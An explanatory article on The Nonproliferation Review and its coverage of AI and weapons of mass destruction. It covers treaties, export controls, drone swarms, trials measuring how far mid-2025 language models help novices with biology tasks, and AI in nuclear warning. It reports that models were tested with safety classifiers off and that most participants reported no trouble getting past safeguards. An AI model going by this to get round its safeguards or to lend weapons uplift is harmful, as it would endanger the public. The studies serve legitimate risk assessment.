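# The Nonproliferation Review and its coverage of AI and weapons risks

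## The journal and the field it served before AI, 1993 to 2017

*The Nonproliferation Review* is a peer-reviewed academic journal about the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the efforts to stop it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), a research and training center in Monterey, California, founded the journal in 1993, and Taylor & Francis publishes it. Most of its articles deal with treaties, inspections, export controls and the weapons programs of particular countries. AI is a recent subject for the journal. It published a special issue on AI and weapons of mass destruction (WMD), a term that covers these three types of weapons and, in many definitions, radiological ones, in the second half of 2026. This was some months after CNS held a conference on AI at Asilomar in California. CNS lists both the issue and the conference on its AI page.

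William Potter, a specialist on the Soviet Union, opened CNS in 1989, four years before the journal began, with two offices and a budget of $35,000. While studying the nuclear trade, he had found that even researchers at the US national laboratories often could not answer basic questions about it, although much of the information was in trade publications. He turned to what people now call open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available material such as trade records, publications and commercial satellite images. By the early 1990s, the US government and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were using the center's database.

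The center belongs to the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. In August 2025 the president of Middlebury College announced that the institute would close and its academic programs would end in 2027. The center is to continue under the college.

### Editors, referees and kinds of article

James Clay Moltz edited the journal from 1993 to 1998. Its current editors are Daniel Horner and Natasha Bajema. A library record for the Monterey Institute of International Studies' *The Nonproliferation Review* dates the first volume to 1993/94, so CNS's list of issues, which begins in 1994, is consistent with a 1993 founding.

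According to the journal's *About this journal* page, at least two anonymous referees read each research article, while a viewpoint (an opinion piece or policy proposal) needs only one outside reader. Book reviews are not peer reviewed. The editors and the guest organizer may vary the procedure for special sections. The *Call for Submissions* adds a fourth category, reports on new developments, and sets limits of 10,000 words for articles, 7,500 for viewpoints and reports, and 4,000 for book reviews. It also invites work on emerging technologies such as 3D printing, cyber operations and counter-space weapons. The list is open-ended but does not mention AI.

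The Nonproliferation Review accepts about 35 percent of submissions. CNS staff write for it, sit on its board and sometimes guest-edit it, but it prints a disclaimer that authors alone are responsible for their facts and opinions, and that publication implies no endorsement by the editors or CNS.

### Reading the dates

Until 2013 the journal normally came out three times a year. Since 2016 each volume has had six issues, usually published in pairs. The volume year is not a reliable guide to when an issue appeared. Volume 27 was for 2020, so volume 31 was for 2024, but CNS did not announce issues 4–6 of that volume until December 15, 2025, in *Nonproliferation Review Publishes First Special Issue on "Beyond Nuclear Deterrence"* (2025). Volume 32, for 2025, was complete in March 2026, when two more issues came out.

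Articles can go online before their issue does, so an article may have a different volume year, issue date and online date. The online date is the best guide to what the author could have known, though the writing was finished earlier. The average wait for a first decision is 82 days, and revision and production follow. Knopf, a political scientist on the editorial board, listed an article as forthcoming in a July CV (Knopf 2025), and it came out in the December issue.

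A year's delay hardly matters for an article on the history of a treaty, but it does for one on AI. If an author tests a particular model and finds that it cannot do something, newer models may well be able to do it by the time the issue closes. Claims about how inspectors work or what a treaty permits should last longer. The volume year can also mislead, since an article in the "2024" volume may discuss events of 2025. The editors once had a faster outlet, an online forum for timely commentary called WMD Junction, but according to its *Contact us* page, it is not soliciting submissions.

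CNS reported in *Nonproliferation Review Volume 32 Published* (2026) that article reads and downloads reached a record in 2025, but it gave no number. Taylor & Francis advertises 68,000 downloads and views a year but does not say which year the figure is from, so the size of the record is unknown.

### Three treaties and how inspectors check them

Nonproliferation means efforts to stop more states or groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Arms control means agreed limits on developing, possessing or using weapons, usually with some way of checking compliance, which is called verification. In 1988 Paul Nitze, a veteran US arms negotiator, told the Senate that verification should allow the United States to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This practical standard doesn't require detecting every violation, and whether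 a treaty meets it depends a great deal on what the weapon is made of.

Nuclear weapons are the easiest to control because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and forbids them to transfer the weapons or help others build them. The other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors audit and measure a state's declared nuclear material, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody diverts it.

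The system's weak point is whatever a state leaves undeclared. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, traces the tightening of the system to two embarrassments. India's 1974 nuclear test prompted a fresh look at export controls, and the discovery of Iraq's secret program led the IAEA to strengthen its safeguards. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors wider access, though several important states have never accepted it. According to exportcontrols.info's *Export Control Resources*, the agreed lists of export-controlled goods also help define what a state must report to the IAEA under the more advanced agreements.

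The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans developing, producing, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Companies file declarations about relevant chemicals, and inspectors visit ordinary industrial plants as well as military sites. By August 2011 they had made more than 4,165 inspections in 81 of the 188 member states. Members have since destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, but as with the NPT, a state may not have declared everything it has.

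The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. *Technology Transfers Relevant to the BTWC* (2005) explains that the treaty's first article forbids members to acquire or keep biological weapons under any circumstances, and its second requires them to destroy existing stocks or divert them to peaceful use. Members negotiated for years over a binding protocol with verification measures, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Verification is difficult for physical as well as political reasons. Germs multiply, so a small sample is enough to start with, and a fermenter that grows a vaccine strain can also grow anthrax. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that much of the equipment is easy to buy for innocent reasons, and that the lack of formal verification makes it easier for a member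 to cheat.

### Dual use, tacit knowledge and nuclear command

That fermenter is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both peaceful and military uses. Governments mostly control such goods through export licenses, which cover less trade than the debate over them might suggest. According to figures given at a U.S. Senate hearing, the US Commerce Department licensed $4.9 billion of dual-use exports in 1996, just under 0.6 percent of all US exports, and approved more than 95 percent of license requests. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that controls make a proliferator's task harder but cannot completely block it.

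A weapons program needs tacit knowledge as well as equipment. Tacit knowledge is practical skill gained by doing the work, such as knowing how a healthy culture looks or why a batch keeps failing, and written instructions do not fully convey it. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, published in a different journal, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past programs, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that gathering the right information and experts did not guarantee success. *Analyzing knowledge production in Soviet bioweapons development*, a case study of a former plant in Kazakhstan, likewise attributes the critical skills to the accumulated experience of the people who worked there.

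If that is right, a recipe alone is less useful than people fear. But the barrier may not be permanent. In a paper that the University of Sussex posted in 2023, James Revill and Catherine Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already weakened parts of it. Most of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is about how much further the barrier can weaken.

Nuclear command and control is a separate matter because it concerns states that already have nuclear weapons. It consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Satellites and radars detect launches, officers judge whether a warning is real, and secure links carry any order to the forces. The system must carry out a leader's valid order and must never launch weapons without one. Changes that help meet one of these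 demands, such as faster warning or fewer people involved, can easily make the other harder to meet.

### Supercomputers: an early argument about computing power

The journal was publishing on whether governments could control computing power decades before anyone proposed limits on AI chips. In the viewpoint *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive*, Arquilla (1996) described the US turn from Cold War restrictions on supercomputer exports toward wide diffusion, and expected it to be good for the economy. Johnston (1998) covered the policy change in detail in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*. The machines mattered because weapons designers could use them to simulate a nuclear explosion instead of conducting a physical test, so a country might improve its warheads without a detectable explosion.

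Export controls on supercomputers worked at first because the machines were huge, few were built, and buyers needed the vendor's engineers long after the sale. This made a computer difficult to buy secretly and even harder to run secretly. That changed in the late 1980s, when other ways to get the same performance appeared. Washington repeatedly revised the controls. In 1993 it raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). In 1995 it sorted countries into four tiers. In the third tier, which included Russia and China, military buyers needed a license for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, and civilian buyers needed one only above 7,000. The exporter, who stood to profit from the sale, decided whether the buyer was military or civilian.

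Then in February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought several American machines for the Chelyabinsk-70 nuclear weapons laboratory. They ran at about 4,500 MTOPS. The seller, Silicon Graphics, had no export license and said Russian officials had told it the computers were for environmental science. But a directory published by the US Commerce Department listed the customer as a nuclear weapons design facility. Buyers in China got around the limit differently, by taking machines rated at about 1,900 MTOPS, just under it, and adding boards to push them well past it. A Senate subcommittee's Republican majority reported that nobody had checked any of the supercomputers sold to China, before or after shipment.

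Little of this information came from any monitoring system. Gary Milhollin, a critic of the sales, told Congress that the United States would probably never have learned of the Russian purchase if Mikhailov had not boasted about it. Congress responded with a law requiring a ten-day interagency review of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries, as well as checks after delivery. Within months the Commerce Department had drafted rules that would reportedly let buyers fill in their own end-use reports.

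It is less clear whether tighter limits could have worked. GAO (1998), the audit office of Congress, reports that a government-commissioned Stanford University study judged American computer technology of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS to be widely available and uncontrollable worldwide. A House committee disputed the conclusions drawn from that study, arguing that machines well below 7,000 MTOPS still mattered for security.

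The two camps also disagreed about a proposed Cray supercomputer sale to India. US reviewers delayed the sale for years, and the Indians built their own supercomputer and marketed it in competition with Cray. Trade advocates called this a disaster. Their opponents answered that the delay had held back India's covert weapons work, which was the purpose of the controls. Johnston finds strong arguments on both sides and favors case-by-case licensing, with the hardest cases referred to the president. His evidence establishes that the machines reached a weapons laboratory, but not that they improved any warhead.

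### Weapons scientists for hire

With chemical and biological weapons, the worry was more about people than machines. *Preventing the Proliferation of Chemical and Biological Weapon Materials and Know-How* (Tucker and Vogel 2000) surveyed what remained of the Soviet programs. The biological program alone had employed roughly 65,000 people. After the Soviet collapse, many lost their jobs, and those still working earned around $100 a month. The *New York Times* reported in 1998 that at least five Russian germ-warfare experts had gone to Iran for $5,000 a month. According to the London *Times*, such recruits had saved Iran years of experiments. A buyer who lacked the tacit knowledge to make these weapons could therefore try to hire people who had it.

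Detecting chemical and biological agents looked even less promising than detecting computers. The agents give off no detectable signature in sealed containers, so Tucker and Vogel doubted that better border and airport checks would stop smugglers. Security at the pathogen collections guarded mostly against outsiders, although theft by an insider was more likely. Some of the successor states had not known what they had inherited. Kazakhstan's government, for example, had only recently learned of an abandoned chemical weapons plant on its territory.

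Much of the evidence that scientists were leaving was thin, resting on press reports and defectors' accounts, and Tucker and Vogel conceded that nobody knew how many had left. Their main proposal did not depend on the number. They wanted the United States to double or triple the roughly $15 million a year it was spending on a Moscow center that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Paying scientists to stay was cheap and did not require anyone to find smuggled vials.

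## AI, autonomy and chemical and biological weapons, 2018 to 2026

The journal's early articles on weapons technology were mostly about what a buyer needed to make a weapon, such as fast computers, germs or people who knew how to use them. *Swarming destruction* (volume 25, 2018), by Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek, is about a later stage, getting the weapon to its target. It covers drone swarms and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bleek was a CNS fellow and taught at the Middlebury Institute, from which Kallenborn had graduated. A news item by Leong describes how they condensed the article into *Drones of Mass Destruction* for the defense website War on the Rocks.

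### Drone swarms as a means of delivery

In the shorter piece, Kallenborn and Bleek define a drone swarm as several unmanned vehicles or weapons that pursue a shared objective and change their behavior on their own as they communicate with one another. This communication is essential. If one drone spots a defense, the others can steer around it, which a hundred drones flying separately could not do. But an enemy can disrupt the whole swarm by jamming its signals.

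Kallenborn and Bleek think drone swarms could help both to deliver nuclear weapons and to defend against them. A defender might put 100,000 cheap drones in a dome over a valuable target, so that an incoming missile would probably hit one, though they admit that a light drone may not be enough to damage a warhead or knock it off course. Swarms might also search the ocean for submarines. An attacker could use them to find air defenses or as decoys. They don't know which side would gain more, but they expect the defensive gains to matter more. Nuclear weapons already do so much damage that better delivery changes little, whereas a state that fears an enemy can stop its missiles may build more of them and behave more aggressively in a crisis.

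Kallenborn and Bleek are more confident about chemical and biological weapons, where they think swarms strongly favor the attacker. Weather and protective gear have always made these weapons unreliable, which is one reason armies have had limited use for them. Swarms with sensors could make delivery more reliable and precise. Precision matters because the moral objection to these weapons is partly that they are indiscriminate. In 1968 a cloud of nerve agent drifted from a US test site in Utah onto a farm and killed thousands of sheep, and the public reaction helped bring about the review that ended the American biological weapons program. They worry that a weapon less prone to such accidents would meet less opposition, but add that law, public opinion and political leaders might still hold states back.

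Swarms could also help find smuggled material, map a contaminated area or clean it up. Kallenborn and Bleek consider these uses less important because attacks are rare and it may not be possible to build reliable detectors that a drone can carry.

They recommend that the Commerce Department restrict exports of drones that can swarm, and that the Pentagon study how adversaries might combine swarms with these weapons. They want Homeland Security to pay for research on detection and decontamination. The State Department, they say, should consider whether existing agreements are adequate, in particular the Missile Technology Control Regime, which restricts individual drones but not swarming. They also want the intelligence agencies to watch Chinese research especially closely.

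The export rules seem the weakest of these proposals. The US government struggled to control supercomputers once buyers could add boards to a machine that was legal to export, and a swarm is even easier to assemble after the sale because swarming depends heavily on software.

Terrorists face a different limit because, according to a Small Wars Journal article, affordable commercial drones carry a few pounds at most, and coordinating many of them takes skills that flying ordinary drones does not. A terrorist group might well prefer something simpler. Kallenborn and Bleek partly answer this by arguing that a more precise weapon needs a smaller payload, but their point applies only to a group that can build a working swarm.

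### Is a swarm itself a weapon of mass destruction?

Kallenborn went further in a 2020 study for a US Air Force research center, claiming that some drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction whatever they carry. A shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point limits the claim to armed, fully autonomous swarms, whose drones move and choose targets by themselves.

Half of the argument is that a bomb's effect has limits, while a buyer can keep adding drones until the swarm passes any casualty threshold a definition might set. Kallenborn cites Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. Those flights were choreographed light shows, so they are evidence that large numbers of drones can fly together, but not that they can coordinate an attack against defenses. The nearest combat example in the article is an attack by ten crude drones on a Russian base in Syria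 in January 2018. The Russians said they had defeated it, and a rebel movement said the attack had destroyed a $400 million missile launcher. Kallenborn trusts neither account.

The rest of the argument is about telling soldiers from civilians. The more drones a swarm has, the harder it is for people to control, so large swarms tend toward autonomy. But an autonomous weapon must distinguish a rifle from a rake, perhaps when it is partly hidden, and must recognize that a wounded soldier may no longer be a legitimate target. Kallenborn thought this might require near-human AI, which was unlikely soon "if ever". That 2020 forecast about AI is a weak basis for calling a weapon inherently indiscriminate. If machines get better at recognizing targets, this half of the argument gets weaker, even as large swarms become more practical. The argument is also in some tension with Kallenborn's earlier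 work with Bleek, in which the danger was that swarms might make chemical and biological weapons more discriminate.

The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty restrict the placement of WMD without defining the term precisely, so Kallenborn argues that labeling these swarms WMD would bring them under both treaties. Existing nonproliferation offices could also handle these swarms. Checking compliance would be very difficult because full autonomy exists mainly in code, which an inspector can't see by looking at the drone.

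Critics object to the term WMD itself as vague, open to political abuse and misleading in treating very different weapons as equal threats. The weapons historian Seth Carus found 20 definitions of it in use within the US government alone. In another article in War on the Rocks, the author recalls that before the Iraq war the term made the public and policymakers more afraid than they would otherwise have been. The author still thinks the definition matters, because it affects decisions about deploying weapons and using force.

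Kallenborn has also conceded that swarms cannot do everything nuclear weapons do. According to a summary from START, a terrorism research consortium, swarms could cause mass casualties but would probably not be effective strategic deterrents. This is a large concession because deterrence is the main reason states give for keeping nuclear weapons.

Israel became the first state to use a drone swarm in combat in May 2021, according to Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones*, a later book chapter that repeats the WMD claim. The Cipher Brief cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Ukraine has begun deploying swarms that run on AI. Both cases support the prediction that swarms would arrive, but because they come from conventional wars, they don't test whether swarms would encourage chemical or biological weapons.

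### Bajema and Zarka: no revolution yet

Most public worry about AI concerns a stage before delivery, that a chatbot could teach an amateur to make a weapon. In November 2023 the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS, 2023) complained that the hype had not yet led to significant empirical research. CNS highlights two AI articles from The Nonproliferation Review, one by Yanliang Pan on tracking nuclear and missile programs and one by Stephen Herzog on the politics of WMD in general, but neither is mainly about whether chatbots could help amateurs make weapons.

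Natasha Bajema, one of the journal's editors, has written at length about AI and weapons development, but for another publisher. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) looked at how AI might affect each stage of weapons development over the next five to ten years. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for the work, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation published it.

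They argue that AI can directly affect a part of weapons work only if somebody has turned that part into data, or if machines already do it and AI can run them better. Much of this has already happened in biology, where companies store the genomes of pathogens as computer files. AI can also act through technologies that turn digital designs into physical things, such as 3D printers, gene synthesis and drones. Kallenborn and Bleek's swarms would fall into this group.

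Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI has so far brought gradual change rather than a revolution. Their chapter on biological weapons is titled "New Efficiencies, Old Hurdles", and the one on chemical weapons "Incremental Gains, Not A Revolution". They think much of the literature leaves out why anyone who wanted such a weapon would choose to use AI. More capability doesn't produce a weapon unless somebody intends to build one, and a group that obtains dangerous material still has to deliver it and keep control of it. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, consider the same issue for governments, weighing scientific advances against military usefulness and bureaucratic interests.

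The weakness of Bajema and Zarka's paper is that it relies on expert opinion. They interviewed specialists, surveyed them and brought them together in a workshop, deliberately favoring people who advise governments. They defend this approach because there are few historical cases to study. That is true, but specialists can share a mistaken assumption. The paper is dated September 2025, and stronger models have since replaced the ones the specialists were judging.

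There is less evidence for checking the experts' claims about chemical weapons than about biological ones. Both controlled studies published in February 2026 are about biology. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm research institute, has hosted a compendium on AI and weapons. Its separate section on chemistry calls for regulation to prevent misuse and for cooperation to uphold the norm against chemical warfare.

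### Two experiments with beginners

Both studies used models from around mid-2025 and compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had only the internet. The main difference is that one took place in a laboratory and the other on computers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together imitate the work of a virology laboratory. Staff told them the goals but not how to reach them. The staff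 who scored the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 percent), and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

This negative result can't rule out much, because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. They calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

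The other measures mostly favored the AI group, which had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight reduction and a substantial increase.

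The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems from eight sets of test questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did a single task each, either with or without AI.

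Zhang and colleagues report that AI made the beginners 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, which is between three and four times as high. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners were not getting all the help available.

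AI made no clear difference on one set of problems. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that set, and they suspect that this removed AI's advantage because nobody had to search for the paper. If they are right, much of AI's help elsewhere was in finding and using written knowledge. The evidence is weak, however, because the participants' instructions for that set were missing a section and some of the models refused to answer.

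### Does AI replace tacit knowledge?

Together, the two studies suggest that the AI of mid-2025 was much better at supplying written information than at replacing hands-on practice. Similar models produced a large gain in on-screen tasks and a small, uncertain one in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI may also be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but nobody in their study handled any equipment, and they call the effect in a physical laboratory an urgent open question.

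But the laboratory trial doesn't fully fit the tacit-knowledge theory. Growing cells was supposed to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners without AI managed it. On another task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, even though this kind of knowledge can be written down. Better models can correct such mistakes, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology already make fewer of them. They also warn against using their result to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

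Still, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work may convey practical skill better than text does. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined individual can do more than experts might expect. But he was not working with living organisms, and one success is not enough to estimate how many people tried and failed. The cell-growing result supports their position better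 because it includes a success rate.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues the opposite, attributing much of the difficulty to combining the stages of a program and keeping a working organization together. Neither experiment tested this. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, split the work into five separate tasks and simplified some of them, so even a beginner who passed them all would not have shown that they could run a project alone. The Belfer Center also counts laboratories, trained staff and equipment as real barriers, but believes these barriers are weakening, partly because some suppliers do not screen orders.

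The same divide between written and practical knowledge limits how much AI can help defend against these weapons. Kathleen Vogel, who surveyed the former Soviet programs for the journal with Jonathan Tucker in 2000, sees uses for AI in spotting illicit research and unusual outbreaks. But Vogel cautions that AI works on recorded or measurable information and is not useful for judging the tacit knowledge involved in weapons work. A system that scans publications and patents could therefore fail to show whether a group has the skill to make a weapon.

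The Center for Nonproliferation Studies article *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 safety report on AI companies that added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards in place in mid-2025 do not seem to have been much of an obstacle. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of the participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past them.

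## AI in nuclear monitoring and command, 2019 to 2026

A secret nuclear program leaves more evidence for computers to analyze than a secret biological one, because it needs large buildings, special materials and years of purchases, some of which appear in satellite images and customs records. Outsiders may soon depend more on such evidence. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts.

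### The special issue

The special issue on AI and WMD probably came out in August 2026 or later, because the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) lists its announcement above an event of July 31, 2026, and the list seems to run from newest to oldest. CNS gives no volume number, guest editors or full contents there, but the issue is probably in volume 33, since volume 32 was complete by March. Yanliang Pan's article on monitoring and Stephen Herzog's essay on restraint appear just above the announcement and probably belong to the issue. CNS also lists Herzog as the journal's editor-in-chief, so the listing that names Horner and Bajema as its editors may be out of date.

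### What machine learning can read

Pan's *Next-Generation OSINT: Machine Learning for Tracking Nuclear and Missile Proliferation* examines how AI is transforming open-source monitoring of nuclear and missile threats, according to CNS's one-line summary. OSINT stands for open-source intelligence, and machine learning is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Pan is a research associate at CNS, where he coordinates work with Chinese counterparts, and has studied the Russian and Chinese nuclear industries. The summary gives no data, methods or results, so readers can't use it to judge how well his approach works.

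Analysts label examples of objects in satellite images, such as cooling towers or missile launchers, and software learns to find similar shapes in new images, but it can only find things that resemble its examples. Other software compares two images of the same place and marks changes, such as a new fence or a large hole in the ground, without identifying what they are for. In 2021 CNS researchers used commercial satellite images to find more than 100 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, China. The silos sat in a regular grid, a pattern that software can learn to find much more easily than a single tunnel entrance on a hillside full of mines.

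Trade records need a lot of cleaning before they can be analyzed. The same company may appear under several spellings, and smugglers have good reason to describe their goods vaguely. Software matches the names, links companies that share an address, a director or a customer, and scores each company by how close it is to known offenders. The scoring is a form of network analysis, the special topic of an issue in the journal's volume 32, with contributions from Philip Baxter, Justin Hastings and Adam Stulberg.

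Software can also translate and sort scientific papers, and count how often researchers write together. Missing papers can be a clue too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb.

All of these methods have too few examples to learn from. There have been few secret enrichment plants, so a program has to learn mostly from declared ones, and a government that wants to hide a plant will avoid making it look like those. A new front company has no history on which to base a network score. Some countries don't publish detailed customs data, so the software may find most of its suspects in the countries with the best records.

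C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, tested automated data preparation and machine learning during two years of work with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which campaigns to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. According to C4ADS's *Signals in the Noise* (2021), automated data preparation could save analysts hundreds of hours and help them find twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual work had. In a baseline study of more than four million records, machine learning could identify 50 new leads.

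C4ADS calls the project a success, and it clearly succeeded in narrowing the search to 50 leads, which a small team can investigate. But it is unclear from that figure how many of the 50 had done something illegal, or how many smugglers the software missed.

### Why most alarms are false

A hypothetical example shows why those missing numbers matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 trade records are illicit, and a classifier (software that sorts records into types) correctly labels 99 percent of the illicit records and 99 percent of the legitimate ones.

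| Invented example | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Illicit | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches all but one of the illicit records, which sounds excellent. But it also raises 9,999 false alarms, because 1 percent of a very large number is still large. Of its 10,098 alerts only 99 are real, or about 1 percent. The general formula, with *p* for the illicit share of all records, *d* for the share of illicit records that the classifier catches and *f* for the share of legitimate ones that it wrongly flags, is

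share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The software still helps an analyst, because about one alert in 100 is illicit, compared with one in 10,000 of all records. But if each alert takes an hour to check, one person would need about five years to check them all. Catching the last illicit record would hardly change that. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would leave only about 100 false alarms, and roughly half the alerts would then be real.

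A second test could do the same job. If it were also right 99 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 98 real cases and 100 false ones would pass both. But two programs trained on the same records will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would help much less than if their mistakes were independent.

Attack warning is a much harder version of this problem. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so real attacks are far rarer than illicit shipments. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a warning system makes one judgment a day and is wrong on 1 percent of quiet days. It would raise three or four false alarms a year, or about 180 in 50 years without an attack. Real warning systems must do far better than that, and they do, but almost any alarm they raise will still be false. An analyst with a suspicious invoice can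 call the supplier and wait a week for an answer, while the officer on duty has minutes and can't ignore every alarm, because one of them could be real.

### Nuclear command, mostly in other journals

The Nonproliferation Review seems to have published little or nothing on AI in nuclear command and control, although the special issue may include something. The debate took place mainly in other journals and at think tanks. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduced a special issue in another journal on AI and the decision to go to war. War on the Rocks returned to the subject in June 2026 with Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, which revisits their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

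James Johnson was working at CNS when he wrote one of the early contributions, *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, which the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published in 2020. He asks what happens when a state decides in advance to let a machine use force or escalate a conflict, and how states and groups without nuclear weapons might use AI to put pressure on nuclear powers. His main warning is about AI decision aids, which he expects to be destabilizing if military planners treat them as a cure for human error. He also worries that fake videos and similar material could make a threat look larger than it is.

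Software classifies a signal as a missile or something else before officers judge the warning. AI can cause problems at that stage even if every later stage formally remains in human hands. This is more plausible than a computer that fires missiles by itself, because it does not require any government to hand over the launch decision.

Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. AI could improve how these systems process, check and present information. The practical choice for early warning is therefore how much more automation to add and where.

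**False warning.** Designers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they must train and test a warning program on missile tests and simulations. The program may then misread something that neither included. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, probably because of sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and because ground radar, which was separate from the satellite system, showed nothing.

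**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. It builds up gradually, as the machine is right in exercise after exercise and the people who check it learn that checking is a waste of effort. When it is finally wrong, they are out of practice and may look for reasons to agree with it. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer classed the plane as an incoming missile. People were in charge of the battery, but they had very little time to question the classification.

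A second source of information helps only if it is independent of the first. The United States looks for confirmation of an attack from two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect heat and radars on the ground. If one AI program combined both into a single assessment, an officer might mistake one judgment for two confirmations. That would remove the kind of check that Petrov used. The two classifiers trained on the same trade records have the same problem.

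A land-based missile takes around 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes much less. Detecting the launch, assessing it, briefing the leader and sending an order all use some of that time, leaving less time to decide. Neighboring countries have even less. In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought a conflict lasting several days, and Perry World House notes that Indian airstrikes reached deep inside Pakistani territory.

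Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early warning and surveillance could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation if it can extend decision time. If software cut a five-minute assessment to one minute, the leader would have four more minutes to think.

The leader might not keep the four minutes. Commanders may come to expect an answer at the machine's speed. An adversary may also use AI to plan faster strikes or to find mobile missiles and submarines, and a state that fears losing its weapons has a reason to fire them earlier. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) treat threats to the survival of a state's nuclear forces and the use of AI in non-nuclear weapons as separate risks, alongside AI in command. Faster assessment therefore gives a leader more time only if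 other uses of AI don't take it away. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) makes a similar but more general point that many of the risks and benefits are heavily interconnected.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

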